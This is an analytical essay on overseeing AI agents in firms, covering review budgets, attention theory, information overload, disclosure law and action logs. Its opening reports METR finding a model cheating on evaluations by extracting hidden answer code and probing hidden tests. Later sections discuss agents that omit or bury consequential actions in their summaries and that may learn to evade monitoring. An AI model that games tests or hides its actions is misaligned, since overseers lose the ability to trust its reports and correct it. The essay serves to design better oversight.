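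The model often got a passing score by breaking the rules or exploiting faults in the test environment. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Elsewhere it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same kind of software. The estimate depended on how METR scored these runs:

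| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | |

The estimate that counts cheating as success is about 24 times the one that counts it as failure. Someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to reject the higher estimate. METR had to find out how the model produced its answers before it could interpret the scores, and any cheating it missed would have inflated even the lowest estimate.

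METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems. The wording of the instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A firm that accepts an agent's code because it passes tests runs a similar risk. The firm has a second check that METR's test lacked, since customers may eventually notice that the program doesn't work. But if developers train away all the cheating they can see, they could leave the cheating that is harder to detect. METR warns that future models that misbehave less visibly may have learned to evade monitoring.

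### Choosing which result to count

Even without cheating, a firm can choose a result that exaggerates what it gains. The study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues, discussed earlier, measured several stages of software production. In its May version, which covers more than 100,000 developers, adopting all three generations of AI coding tools had these estimated effects:

| Measure | Increase |
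|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The September version found a larger rise in commits but the same rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

A manager who judged the tools by commits would therefore think they had helped far more than one who judged them by releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the slower human steps, such as review, so it doesn't show that developers were padding their figures. They estimate that extra AI output can replace very little of this human work.

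Releases aren't a perfect measure either, since a firm can release software that nobody wants. Customer use is closer to what the firm cares about, but it takes longer to measure and depends on advertising, competitors and chance. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or customers haven't found them yet. The conditions for relying on results often conflict. A firm can count commits within minutes and attribute each to an agent, but it may wait months to learn whether the software was useful and still not know which agent deserves the credit.

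### Rare disasters and unacceptable methods

Good average results are weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose each job that the example firm gives an agent saves $10, but has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying records worth $20 million. The average loss is $20 a job, twice the saving. At 125,000 jobs a year, the firm would have an 88% chance of avoiding a disaster for one year and a 54% chance of avoiding one for five. It would record savings of $1.25 million every year until the disaster happened.

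To justify the work from results alone, the firm would have to show that the risk of a disaster is below one in two million per job. This would take about 6 million jobs without a disaster, or 48 years, by the rule for zero findings given earlier.

Checking actions may reveal the danger much sooner than checking outcomes. Suppose the agent switches off the backup system in one job out of 1,000, and the records are lost if the main system fails at the same time, which also has a one in 1,000 chance. Reviewers who read the full logs of ten random jobs a day would find a disabled backup about every 100 working days. A program that searched every log for the command would find one about every two days, but somebody would have to know to search for it.

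Some methods are wrong even if they never lead to a bad result. An agent could collect an overdue debt by pretending to be a court official, or win a contract by reading a competitor's private messages. In many places the firm would have broken the law, but it would see only the paid invoice or new contract it had asked for. The debtor might never complain. Measuring the debt collected more accurately wouldn't expose the deception, because the amount is the same whether or not the agent was honest. The firm has to forbid such methods in advance and check that agents obey.

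### A mixed regime for the example firm

The example firm could combine limits on actions with checks on results. Assume that 60 of its 500 daily jobs involve costly or irreversible steps, and that the reviewers still have six hours each, or 1,800 minutes in total.

| Control | What it covers each day | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | All 50,000 actions | None, once set up |
| Review of plans | 60 jobs with costly or irreversible steps | 600 minutes, at 10 each |
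| Checks of results | 200 of the other 440 jobs | 600 minutes, at 3 each |
| Reading full logs | 40 finished jobs | 600 minutes, at 15 each |

The hard limits forbid any agent from switching off backups, impersonating an official or changing a supplier's bank details. Software can enforce some of these limits exactly by withholding the necessary permission. Impersonation is harder to prevent because it depends on the wording of a message, so the firm would need an automated reviewer, which will sometimes be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a review can record a rejection without stopping the action. The firm should therefore test the limits from time to time by attempting forbidden actions in a safe copy of its system.

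Within the limits, agents doing ordinary jobs choose their own methods. A program compares each of the 440 results with the firm's accounts, and people check 200 of the results for problems the accounts wouldn't show, such as a complaint that an agent closed without solving. Similarly, when work is moderately uncertain in Prendergast's model, the principal rules out the least promising tasks and lets the agent choose among the others.

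For the 60 costly or irreversible jobs, a person reads the plan before the work starts, because people may read plans more carefully than single commands. The evidence is that they reject plans at a higher rate. Because an agent can depart from its plan, the approval should cover only the payments, files and recipients the plan names. An agent that needs anything else has to submit a new plan.

The 40 logs include some from jobs with poor results. *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* shows that in a variety of cases the best policy is to investigate an agent's actions only when output falls below a critical level. With AI agents, this policy would miss the kind of cheating METR found, since a cheating agent gets good scores. The firm could read 20 logs from jobs with poor results, 10 from jobs whose results look too good, and 10 from jobs drawn at random.

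Reviewers can also vary what they check. Khalil and Lawarree (2001) show that a principal with several measures of performance gains by choosing which to check after the work is done, if faking all of them wouldn't be worthwhile for the agent. Complete logs make this possible. The firm could compare repeat complaints one week and refund sizes the next, so that agents trained to do well on one measure wouldn't always pass.

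### Putting a price on harm that has not happened

Liability and insurance can make a firm consider the risk of a disaster before one happens. If the firm has to pay for the damage, the one-in-a-million risk costs it an average of $2.5 million a year. An insurer who knew the risk would charge at least that much. The firm would then see in its first year that the work loses money, because the premium exceeds the $1.25 million it saves.

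Liability alone may be too weak, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. If the damage falls on customers and the firm is worth $5 million, its own expected loss is only about $625,000 a year. It gains by continuing, and the customers bear the rest of the risk. A requirement to carry enough insurance would close this gap.

Catalini and colleagues expect insuring results to become a valuable business in its own right, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A supplier would sell an agent's work with a promise to pay if the work went wrong, and investors would judge the supplier by how well it could price and absorb rare losses. They also want governments to adopt liability rules that make firms bear these losses, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones.

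The insurer still has to estimate the risk, and it too has only a short record of results. If it estimated the chance of disaster at one in ten million, it might charge $250,000, and the firm would go ahead with work that does more harm than good. House insurers can spread their risk because most houses don't burn down at the same time, but thousands of firms may use copies of one model, and a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

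Insurance can also make the firm less careful, since someone else pays for much of the damage. An insurer may respond by requiring hard limits, planted faults and access to the logs, and by raising the premium of a firm that fails its inspections. The insurer then needs people who can examine how agents work. If many customers use the same model, the insurer can study it once and use what it learns for all of them, but it must still check each customer's instructions and permissions separately.

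## How firms distribute attention

The calculations for the example firm treat its five reviewers as a single pool of 30 hours a day. In a real firm, each reviewer would see a different part of the agents' work and report to their own manager, and the managers would meet to discuss some of what they heard. What the firm notices would therefore depend on how it divides the work and passes on reports, as well as on how many hours people spend reading.

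### Ocasio's three principles

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that a firm's behaviour results from how it channels the attention of its decision-makers. Attention, in his sense, includes noticing and interpreting things as well as spending time on them. Its objects are issues (problems, opportunities and threats) and answers (the plans, routines and projects people could use in response). The theory has three principles:

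1. Focus of attention: people can consider only a few issues and answers at a time, and what they do depends on which ones they consider.
2. Situated attention: which issues they consider depends on the situation they are in, more than on their personal characteristics.
3. Structural distribution of attention: the firm's rules, resources and relationships create those situations, for example by determining who attends a meeting or receives a report.

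For the second principle, Ocasio relies on field experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People dropped less litter where a single piece already lay on the ground than where there was none, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. Ocasio expects small details to matter in firms too. A committee that meets in a factory is likely to think more about production than one that meets at headquarters, and its agenda affects how long it spends on each issue. People who aren't in the room can also shape the discussion, as a chief executive often does with the board committee that sets executives' pay.

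Ignoring most issues can be sensible. Ocasio points out that people work faster and more accurately when they concentrate on a few things. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) reach a related result with an economic model in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*. When attention is scarce, the best organisation adapts only a few tasks to events, coordinates those tasks through communication, and runs the rest on a plan set in advance. A firm that discusses three of its agents' tasks every week and leaves 30 to fixed rules may therefore have its priorities right.

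### Simon and the garbage can

Ocasio presents his theory as a return to Herbert Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Simon argued that people can't consider every option and consequence, and that organisations direct their attention to some and away from others. He described major decisions that grew out of many smaller ones by individuals and committees, without any board or officer having made them. In Ocasio's view, later writers kept Simon's point about limited minds but often neglected how organisations direct people's attention.

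*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), an influential later theory, describes a much less orderly process. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice are four streams that flow through an organisation almost independently. The paper compares each occasion to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution can come before its problem, as when a firm buys a computer and then looks for a use for it.

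In the model, an organisation can make a choice in three ways. In resolution, people work on the problems attached to the choice until they solve them. In oversight, they make the choice quickly, before any problem becomes attached to it. In flight, the problems move to another choice, and people then make the original one without having solved anything.

Cohen and colleagues simulated 324 situations, each with 20 problems, ten choices and ten decision-makers. On average, the organisation failed to make only one of the ten choices but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. The amount of work varied, while the effective energy available stayed at 66 units:

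| Load | Energy needed to solve every problem | Choices made by oversight or flight |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 22 | 45% |
| Moderate | 44 | 70% |
| Heavy | 66 | 64% |

Even with three times the energy they needed, the simulated organisations made almost half their choices without solving a problem. The cause was how people and problems moved between choices, not a shortage of hours. Both went to whichever choice seemed closest to completion, so they tended to follow each other from one to the next.

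These movements are assumptions of the model, in which problems have no priorities except those built into the organisation's structure. Cohen and colleagues intended the model for "organized anarchies" such as universities, which have unclear goals, poorly understood methods and participants who come and go, though they thought most organisations behave this way some of the time. A firm whose managers don't understand how its agents work, and who attend meetings irregularly, would have two of these three features. Ocasio gives more weight than the garbage-can model does to rules, norms and how each person processes information.

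### An aviation regulator and a phone maker

*Competition and Beyond* (Sullivan, 2010) studied how problems compete for attention at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator. It followed rules that the FAA proposed in response to accidents and incidents between 1983 and 2000. Some involved human problems and others non-human ones, such as aircraft faults. When the FAA was proposing rules, the two types competed for attention, and the type with more problems got most of it.

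The pattern changed when the FAA finalised its rules. According to a summary by Sullivan's university, HKUST (2011), new problems raised the likelihood of finalising rules by 4.4%, but finalisation had no significant relation to the rules' importance. Under this pressure, the FAA favoured simpler rules, such as those involving fewer interest groups. The agency finished more of its older rules, apparently by working with more urgency and choosing easier ones. This suggests that staff hours weren't the only limit, because new problems should otherwise have delayed the older rules. The study isn't an experiment, so something else, such as pressure from politicians after a crash, could have affected both the count of problems and the pace of rulemaking.

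*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examined how attention differed between levels of the phone maker Nokia from 2005 to 2010. It drew on 76 interviews, mainly with Nokia managers and engineers. Nokia's share of smartphone sales fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010 as Apple's iPhone and phones running Google's Android gained ground.

Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and one manager recalled that the chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting. Top managers focused on competitors and investors, while middle managers focused mostly on their superiors, whom many feared. Middle managers often agreed to deadlines they thought impossible and kept quiet about delays. One described moving the points on a chart to make progress look better before a supervisor presented the chart to executives.

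The top managers had little expertise in software, so they couldn't easily tell that the reports were wrong. One recalled that phones came out a year or two late but were always described as "one or two months" away, so nobody began improvements that would have taken six months. The executives also preferred managers who promised quick results, which sidelined those who gave realistic warnings. The software units could talk to top managers directly, so a missing communication channel wasn't the main problem.

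The people interviewed knew that the company had failed, which may have affected their memories. Vuori and Huy tried to limit this by asking about specific events, comparing accounts from different levels and checking documents from the time. They also sent their findings to 331 former managers and asked particularly for disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings. But a study of one failed company can't show how often fear has this effect. Vuori and Huy mention that Steve Jobs also frightened managers at Apple, but understood the technology well enough that they couldn't easily mislead him.

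### Why equal hours don't mean equal oversight

Ocasio's theory predicts that two firms with the same agents and the same review time will notice different faults if they organise the work differently. Suppose the example firm's 50,000 daily actions belong to 5,000 supplier files, with ten actions in each. One firm reviews 600 actions picked individually at random. Another picks 60 whole files, also 600 actions in total, and gives each file to one reviewer.

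One possible fault appears only when a reviewer compares two actions. For example, one agent changes a supplier's bank details and another pays an invoice an hour later, and each action looks ordinary without the other. A different fault appears in every action in a file, such as using the wrong currency for that supplier. If reviewers recognise whatever is visible to them, the chances of finding one such fault are:

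| Fault | Single actions | Whole files |
|---|---|---|
| Visible only from two particular actions | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 83 |
| Visible in any of the file's ten actions | 1 in 9 | 1 in 83 |

If one fault of each type occurred every day, the first firm would find a currency error about every nine working days but see both halves of a suspicious payment about once in 28 years. The second firm would find each type about every four months. The 28-year estimate is optimistic, because two different reviewers might receive the two halves and never compare them.

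### Which reports reach a meeting

A fault may be found but never reported to anyone with the authority to fix it. No study cited here tests Ocasio's theory on a firm staffed by AI agents, so applying it to one is an inference. Suppose the example firm's managers meet for an hour a week, long enough to discuss 12 items for five minutes each, but the departments send in 60.

If the firm's review meeting covers only the 12 incidents with the largest losses, and each of these cost over $1,000, the firm will never discuss a $60 error there. That error may still be its most expensive problem if agents repeat it 100 times a week, costing $6,000 a week. Grouping incidents by cause would put the error on the agenda, but the firm would then risk missing a single odd payment that was the first sign of a new fault.

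The order in which problems arrive can also matter. In the garbage-can simulations with a hierarchy of problems, the organisation solved 25% of the less important problems that arrived late, compared with 44% to 48% of the problems in each of the other groups. A department that sends in its report on the morning of the meeting may face similar odds. Managers under pressure may also deal first with whatever is easiest to settle, as at the FAA.

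### Who owns a problem between two agents

The suspicious payment shows how a problem can be noticed and reported but left unresolved. A reviewer who notices an unusual change of bank details may report it to the manager of supplier records, who sees that the change followed the procedure and leaves the rest to payments. The payments manager sees a valid invoice. Cohen and colleagues use "latency" for the time when part of the organisation recognises a problem but nobody connects it with a decision they are about to make.

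The firm could make one manager responsible for payments to suppliers from start to finish, including changes of bank details. The simulations suggest that giving each problem a fixed place makes decisions more likely to resolve problems, but that problems also tend to wait longer for a decision they can attach to. When each problem could attach to only one choice, 58% of completed choices resolved problems, compared with 26% when any problem could attach to any choice.

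Any division of responsibility leaves boundaries between the areas people are responsible for. A thousand agents form almost 500,000 pairs, too many for a firm to make someone responsible for each. If the firm groups its agents into ten processes, there are 45 pairs of processes, few enough for managers to decide in advance who handles a problem that affects both processes in a pair.

### When agents write the summaries and set the agenda

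A firm has a strong reason to let agents summarise the reports, since its managers may not have time to read them all. An agent that reads all 60 reports could also connect the changed bank details with the payment, which no single department would do.

An agent that chooses which 12 of 60 items go to a managers' meeting influences which issues the managers can consider and which ones stand out. Ocasio uses the word "players" for people and groups who shape decisions by influencing others' attention, even if they take no part in the decisions themselves. An agent can have much the same effect. The managers may believe they are in control because they make every decision at the meeting, though they never learn about the other 48 items.

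An AI agent that summarises reports can produce the kind of optimistic account that misled Nokia's executives, even if it fears no one. If managers try several versions of its instructions and keep the one whose summaries they like best, they may choose a version that leaves out delays. Managers can check summaries against the original reports, but this helps only if they understand the work well enough to recognise a misleading summary.

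The agenda's format can introduce another bias. If the instructions ask for a recommended action with every item, the agent may favour problems it already has a solution for. Managers could approve 12 sensible fixes in a meeting and never discuss why customers are leaving, because no agent had a fix to propose. Cohen and colleagues' description of solutions in search of problems would fit such a firm well, since agents can produce proposals far faster than managers can consider them.

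The firm could let the agent choose nine of the twelve items, have a reviewer nominate one, and draw two at random from the reports the agent left out. The last three items take up 15 minutes of the hour, and some of the random ones will be trivial. If managers often find the random items more important than the agent's choices, they have a reason to change its instructions.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

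Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they use proxies, commonly the number of times certain words appear in a company's letters to shareholders. But these letters may reflect what the firm wants investors to believe. After the iPhone appeared, Nokia's chief executive publicly dismissed the need to change the company's thinking while privately pressing managers for touch screens, so a count of his public words would have given a false picture of what he was focused on.

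If researchers infer that a firm attended to an issue from the fact that it acted on it, no evidence could contradict the principle that firms act on what they attend to. Joseph and colleagues (2024) report in *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm* that the theory defines strategy as the firm's pattern of attention. Under that definition, attention can't also cause strategy.

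Ocasio conceded in 1997 that the theory was at an early stage and its mechanisms very general. He suggested testing them with methods such as field experiments, direct observation, simulations and text analysis. His later article *Attention to Attention* (2011) distinguishes the outlook people bring to a situation, their sustained engagement with an issue, and the selection that results. These distinctions make it easier to say what a proxy for attention measures. Shareholder letters may reveal something about outlook, while meeting minutes record which issues people selected but not how carefully they considered them.

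The example firm could test Ocasio's third principle without measuring attention. On randomly chosen days, it could give its reviewers cases sorted by supplier instead of by type of action, keeping the hours and the number of planted two-part faults the same. If reviewers caught equally many faults under both arrangements, the principle would have failed in a case where it should apply. If they caught more when the cases were sorted by supplier, the firm would know which arrangement to use for this kind of fault, but the result would do little to answer larger questions, such as why Nokia kept its old software for so long.

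## Burying important facts in abundant information

False reports misled Nokia's executives, but a true report can also mislead if it is so long that its reader misses the one fact that matters. Most research on this is about companies that have to disclose information to customers or investors, who are in much the same position as a manager receiving reports from AI agents.

### Why silence should give bad news away

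Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 why a seller who can prove the truth may be unable to hide it. Suppose a product is worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows which. If all sellers stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $50. Sellers whose products are worth more than $50 gain by proving it. The remaining products are now worth $25 on average, so sellers with products above $25 prove their value too. This continues until only the sellers of worthless products stay silent, and buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has a worthless product.

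Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if sellers can't forge proof, disclosure costs little, and buyers know the seller has the information. Buyers must also notice when a fact is missing, which they can't do if they can't read everything the seller sends.

Suppose a bank offers an account that is worth $100 a year to 60% of customers but, because of its fees, costs the other 40% $50. Which group a customer belongs to depends on how she would use the account. She can find out by reading the one page that lists the fees, but the bank doesn't know. A customer who hasn't read the page should open the account, since she gains $40 on average. One who has read it opens the account only if it suits her, and gains $60 on average, so the page is worth $20 to her. She has time for 50 pages and has to pick them at random:

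| Pages the bank sends | Chance that she finds the fees | Average value of the disclosure to her |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $20 |
| 100 | 50% | $10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | $1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 10 cents |

A customer given ten pages can read them all and know for certain if the bank left out the fees. If she is given 1,000 pages and hasn't found the fees, she can't tell whether they are missing or on a page she hasn't read. If she initially thought there was a 10% chance that the bank had left them out, reading 50 pages without finding them raises her estimate only to about 10.5%, so she has almost no reason to treat the bank like a seller who stayed silent.

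### How a sender chooses to overload the reader

Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, models this choice. A buyer considers a purchase that will bring a gain or a loss. Without more information, she buys if the chance of a gain exceeds

loss / (gain + loss)

For the bank account, this threshold is 50/150, or one third, so a customer who expects a 60% chance of a gain will open it by default. Anything more she learns can only lose the bank a sale, so the bank would prefer to send nothing. If she were inclined to refuse, the bank would instead draw her attention to the facts most likely to persuade her.

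Suppose the law requires the bank to disclose its fees. Persson shows that as sending becomes cheaper, a seller in this position adds more and more irrelevant material, and the buyer ends up deciding as she would have without the law. A simple calculation illustrates the seller's choice. If the bank would lose $100,000 of business if every customer found the fees, and each page costs q dollars to produce, it wants the number of pages M that minimises

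qM + $100,000 × 50/M

At $5 a page, the best length is 1,000 pages. If the price falls to five cents, the best length rises to 10,000 pages, and the chance that a customer finds the fees drops from 5% to 0.5%.

The reader in Persson's model also reacts to the amount of information. If the bank's customer values the time it takes to read a page at 50 cents, she will read a ten-page document in which each page is worth $2 to her on average. In a 1,000-page document, each page is worth about two cents on average, so she won't open it.

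In the model, the buyer can't infer anything from a document's length. The seller doesn't know what she will conclude from the relevant fact, so every seller whose customers buy by default has the same reason to add pages. If sellers with nothing to fear wrote short documents, buyers would be suspicious of long ones and unravelling could start again.

Requiring clear language doesn't fully solve the problem, because a seller can complicate the product instead. Persson's example is a landlord who replaces a single rent with separate charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in. Each charge may be clear, but a tenant who can study only two of them learns little about the total.

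Persson cites a Pew Health Group study of checking account disclosures from the ten largest American banks. The study found that the disclosures had a median length of 111 pages and that none put the key fees on a single page. This fits the model but isn't evidence of the banks' motives, since lawyers who want to avoid lawsuits also write long documents.

### When many senders compete

Overload can arise even if no sender wants to hide anything. In another version of Persson's model, many sellers compete for a buyer who can examine only two offers closely. When sending offers is expensive, only sellers with good offers send them, and more offers help the buyer. As sending gets cheaper, sellers with poor offers join in, and the buyer has to spend effort sorting the good from the poor. From then on, more messages lower her understanding, and eventually good offers are so rare that she gives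 up sorting and picks at random.

Each seller ignores the fact that its message makes the others' messages less likely to be read. Timothy Van Zandt (2004) and Simon Anderson and André de Palma (2009) treat this as congestion, like traffic on a crowded road. In their models, making messages more expensive to send can help readers, because senders know what their messages contain and will stop sending the least valuable ones.

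Suppose a manager reads 20 messages a day, chosen at random from those received. Twenty senders have important messages, each worth $50 to its sender if the manager reads it, and 980 have trivial ones worth $1. If sending is free, everyone sends, and the manager reads 0.4 important messages on average. With a charge of ten cents, people send trivial messages until the total reaches 200, when the chance of being read falls to 10%. The manager then reads two important messages on average. A charge of $1 stops all the trivial messages, and the manager reads all 20 important ones. The average gain to each sender of an important message rises from $1 when sending is free to $49 after paying the $1 charge.

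The charge works here because important messages are worth more to their senders. An AI agent may gain nothing from reporting a serious fault, so a charge could deter it from sending the report.

### What investors missed in annual reports

Investors can make money by finding disclosed facts, so they are a demanding test of whether readers overlook them. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier. Annual reports grew about sixfold over the period. The average one had 44,430 words, which takes about three hours to read at 250 words a minute.

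The comparison used four measures of similarity. One divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, for a score of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares two of eight with the first sentence, for a score of 0.25.

One portfolio bought shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and bet against those whose reports had changed most. It earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month more than standard measures of risk would predict. When the portfolio was based only on changes in the section on risks, it earned 1.88% a month more than predicted. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, and fell only later, as the bad news emerged in other ways.

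Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen give the example of Baxter, a medical company that mentioned its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often in its annual report of February 23, 2010 than in the previous year's. Baxter also warned of "substantial additional charges" related to the pump, having mentioned only additional charges the year before. The share price didn't react. About two months later, newspapers reported tighter regulation of such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares lost more than 20% in two weeks.

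Inattention is a plausible explanation, because the effect was weaker when more investors had downloaded both years' reports and so could compare them. Financial tables usually print last year's figures beside this year's, but readers have to compare the text themselves. The results don't show that companies buried the news on purpose. The excess returns may partly reflect risks that the standard measures leave out, though that wouldn't easily explain why the changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies.

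A program can find such changes in seconds. Harvard Magazine (2019) reports that others have replicated the results several times and that some financial firms now specialise in comparing documents. A long document hides a fact much less effectively once readers have software designed to find that kind of fact.

### Whether Friday is a good day for bad news

A sender can also choose a moment when readers are busy. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2009) found that share prices reacted 15% less at first to profit announcements made on a Friday than to those made on other days, and 70% more in the following weeks. Trading volume was also 8% lower. About 60% of the total reaction to Friday announcements was delayed, compared with 40% for other days. In the paper's model, managers who care about the short-term share price release sufficiently bad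 news when more investors are distracted.

Later work casts doubt on the Friday effect. *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Vedrashko, 2016) describes a study by Vedrashko, Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin that compared companies that had ever announced anything on a Friday with companies that never had. The companies with Friday announcements got weaker reactions on every weekday, and their Fridays were no different from their other days, so the apparent effect came from the kind of company that announces on Fridays. *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?* (Chapple, Duong and Truong, 2021) reports that in the United States, correcting for this difference between companies leaves a Friday effect for profit announcements but removes it for others. Chapple, Duong and Truong found no Friday effect in Australia.

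Companies may still time earnings news strategically, but in a narrower way. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) found that the worst profit news came out on Friday evenings, and that insiders then traded in the direction of the news. The evidence that investors miss changes in long reports is stronger than the evidence that they stop paying attention on Fridays.

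### The avalanche and the buried fact

American securities law has tried to discourage both leaving out facts and burying them. According to Langevoort (2025), the main rule against securities fraud lets companies stay silent by default but forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they omit an important fact.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how important a fact must be before omitting it can break the law. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that a document asking shareholders to approve the company's sale had left out facts about the buyer's control over TSC and the terms of the deal. A lower court had counted any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. It warned that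 under a lower standard, managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

The warning makes economic sense. A company that fears a $100,000 penalty for an omission and pays $5 per extra page should include any page with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of mattering. If each page costs five cents, the threshold falls to 1 in 2 million. A cautious company with nothing to hide may therefore write as long a document as one that wants to confuse its readers.

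Under the buried-facts doctrine, courts can treat a fact as inadequately disclosed if its presentation obscures it. According to Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015), the doctrine covers facts hidden in a very long document and facts scattered so that a reasonable investor wouldn't connect them. In the earlier example, the changed bank details and the invoice paid an hour later would be scattered facts.

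Courts seldom invoke the doctrine, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020). The first Delaware court to apply it, in 1985, accepted the disclosure of stock options on pages 30 and 31 of a document sent to shareholders. A later court expected all the important facts about a financial adviser's possible conflicts of interest to appear "in plain English in one place". How deep in a document a fact must be to count as buried remains a matter of judgment.

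### Three ways an agent's report can hide a fact

An AI agent can produce too much text unintentionally, because nobody chooses the length with a reader in mind. The reading load on Anthropic's non-technical staff, described earlier, is good evidence that this happens. It is much less clear how many important facts people miss as a result.

A short summary can leave out the most important step. Suppose an agent settles a supplier's complaint in 100 actions, one of which changes the supplier's bank details, and reports that it has resolved the complaint and sent the payment. The manager could read every word of this report without learning of the change. She also can't treat missing actions as a warning sign, because any useful summary leaves out most of the 100 actions, and nearly all of those left out are harmless.

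Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this risk compression. They describe a second risk, substitution, in which the system that acted also writes the explanation and checks the result. A person who reviews only that explanation then has no independent basis for judging it. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers, to see which controls a reader could clearly identify:

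| Control | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| A check placed before consequential actions | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair harm | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

The systems may have controls that the documents don't describe. One person did the main coding, and the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail. It's plausible that compressed summaries omit decisive steps, but the audit didn't measure how often they do.

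The example firm could measure how often its agents' summaries leave out important facts. Its reviewers could read the full logs of 200 finished jobs, mark the most consequential step in each, and check whether the agent's summary includes it. At 15 minutes a log, this would take 50 hours, or less than two days for the five reviewers. If summaries omitted the step in 10% of jobs, the estimate would usually be within about four percentage points of the true rate.

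An agent might also conceal something deliberately, by leaving it out or by presenting it so that a reader is unlikely to notice it. Persson's analysis of a single seller would then apply especially strongly, because an agent can produce extra text with almost no effort. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is related evidence, but cheating on a test isn't the same as hiding an action from the person who assigned the work, and METR's tests don't measure how often agents hide actions in ordinary use.

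The difference affects which remedies work. A search program can find a fact in a log that is too long to read, and comparing a summary with the log can reveal what the summary omits. If an agent has kept the fact out of its own account altogether, the firm needs a record the agent can't alter, such as the bank's list of payments.

### Remedies and what they cost

A length limit helps readers notice when an important fact is missing. If the bank may send only ten pages, its customer can read them all and will see whether they list the fees. But a sender who wants to hide a fact will cut it first unless another rule requires its disclosure. A limit may also remove details that a specialist needs. The example firm could avoid this by limiting summaries to one page while keeping the full logs available.

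Requiring senders to put the most important facts first would help a customer who reads only 50 of 1,000 pages, provided the ranking is honest. The sender usually knows the facts best but may have reasons to rank an embarrassing one low, and an agent may misjudge what its manager considers important. Reviewers could test the ranking by checking random items from the bottom of each list, as suggested for the managers' agenda, but this takes time. Managers may also be less inclined to read past the top items if the rankings are usually right.

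Managers can also set the questions themselves, such as whether any action changed where money goes or went beyond the original request. If an agent leaves one blank, the manager knows what is missing, as unravelling requires. It is also easier to prove that an answer is false than that a choice of emphasis is misleading. With five questions on each of its 500 daily jobs, the example firm would get 2,500 answers a day, but software could pass on only the worrying ones. Questions that are too broad would produce too many false alarms, as a poor escalation rule does, and a fixed list doesn't cover problems that its author didn't foresee.

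Penalties for omission encourage senders to include more, which can lead to the avalanche the Supreme Court feared. An agent would have a similar incentive if its developers penalised missing facts in training but didn't penalise length. Treating a buried fact as an omission removes the advantage of padding, because disclosing a fact on page 700 then protects the sender no better than leaving it out. However, someone has to decide afterwards whether a reasonable reader would have found the fact, and honest senders can't be sure in advance what will count as buried. The example firm could make the test more predictable by giving each report to a reviewer for three minutes and counting as disclosed only what the reviewer could then recall. Its five reviewers could test all 500 reports in a day, but they would have only five hours left between them for everything else.

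## What complete action logs can and cannot do

A log that nobody reads today may still be useful next month. If an agent's summary leaves out a change to a supplier's bank details, an investigator can find it in the full log after the supplier complains. The log's value depends on what the firm uses it for and how soon someone has to read it.

| Use | What the firm needs besides the log | How late someone can read it |
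|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing events | Time to search, and knowledge of the work | Until the firm deletes the log |
| Assigning responsibility | Evidence of who could have acted | Months or years later |
| Compensating victims | A way to identify them, and money | Before legal deadlines pass |
| Improving the system | Someone who can correct the fault | At any time, but the fault continues meanwhile |
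| Deterring misconduct | People with something to lose | While a penalty is still possible |
| Stopping harm in progress | The authority and means to halt the agents | Before the harm is done |

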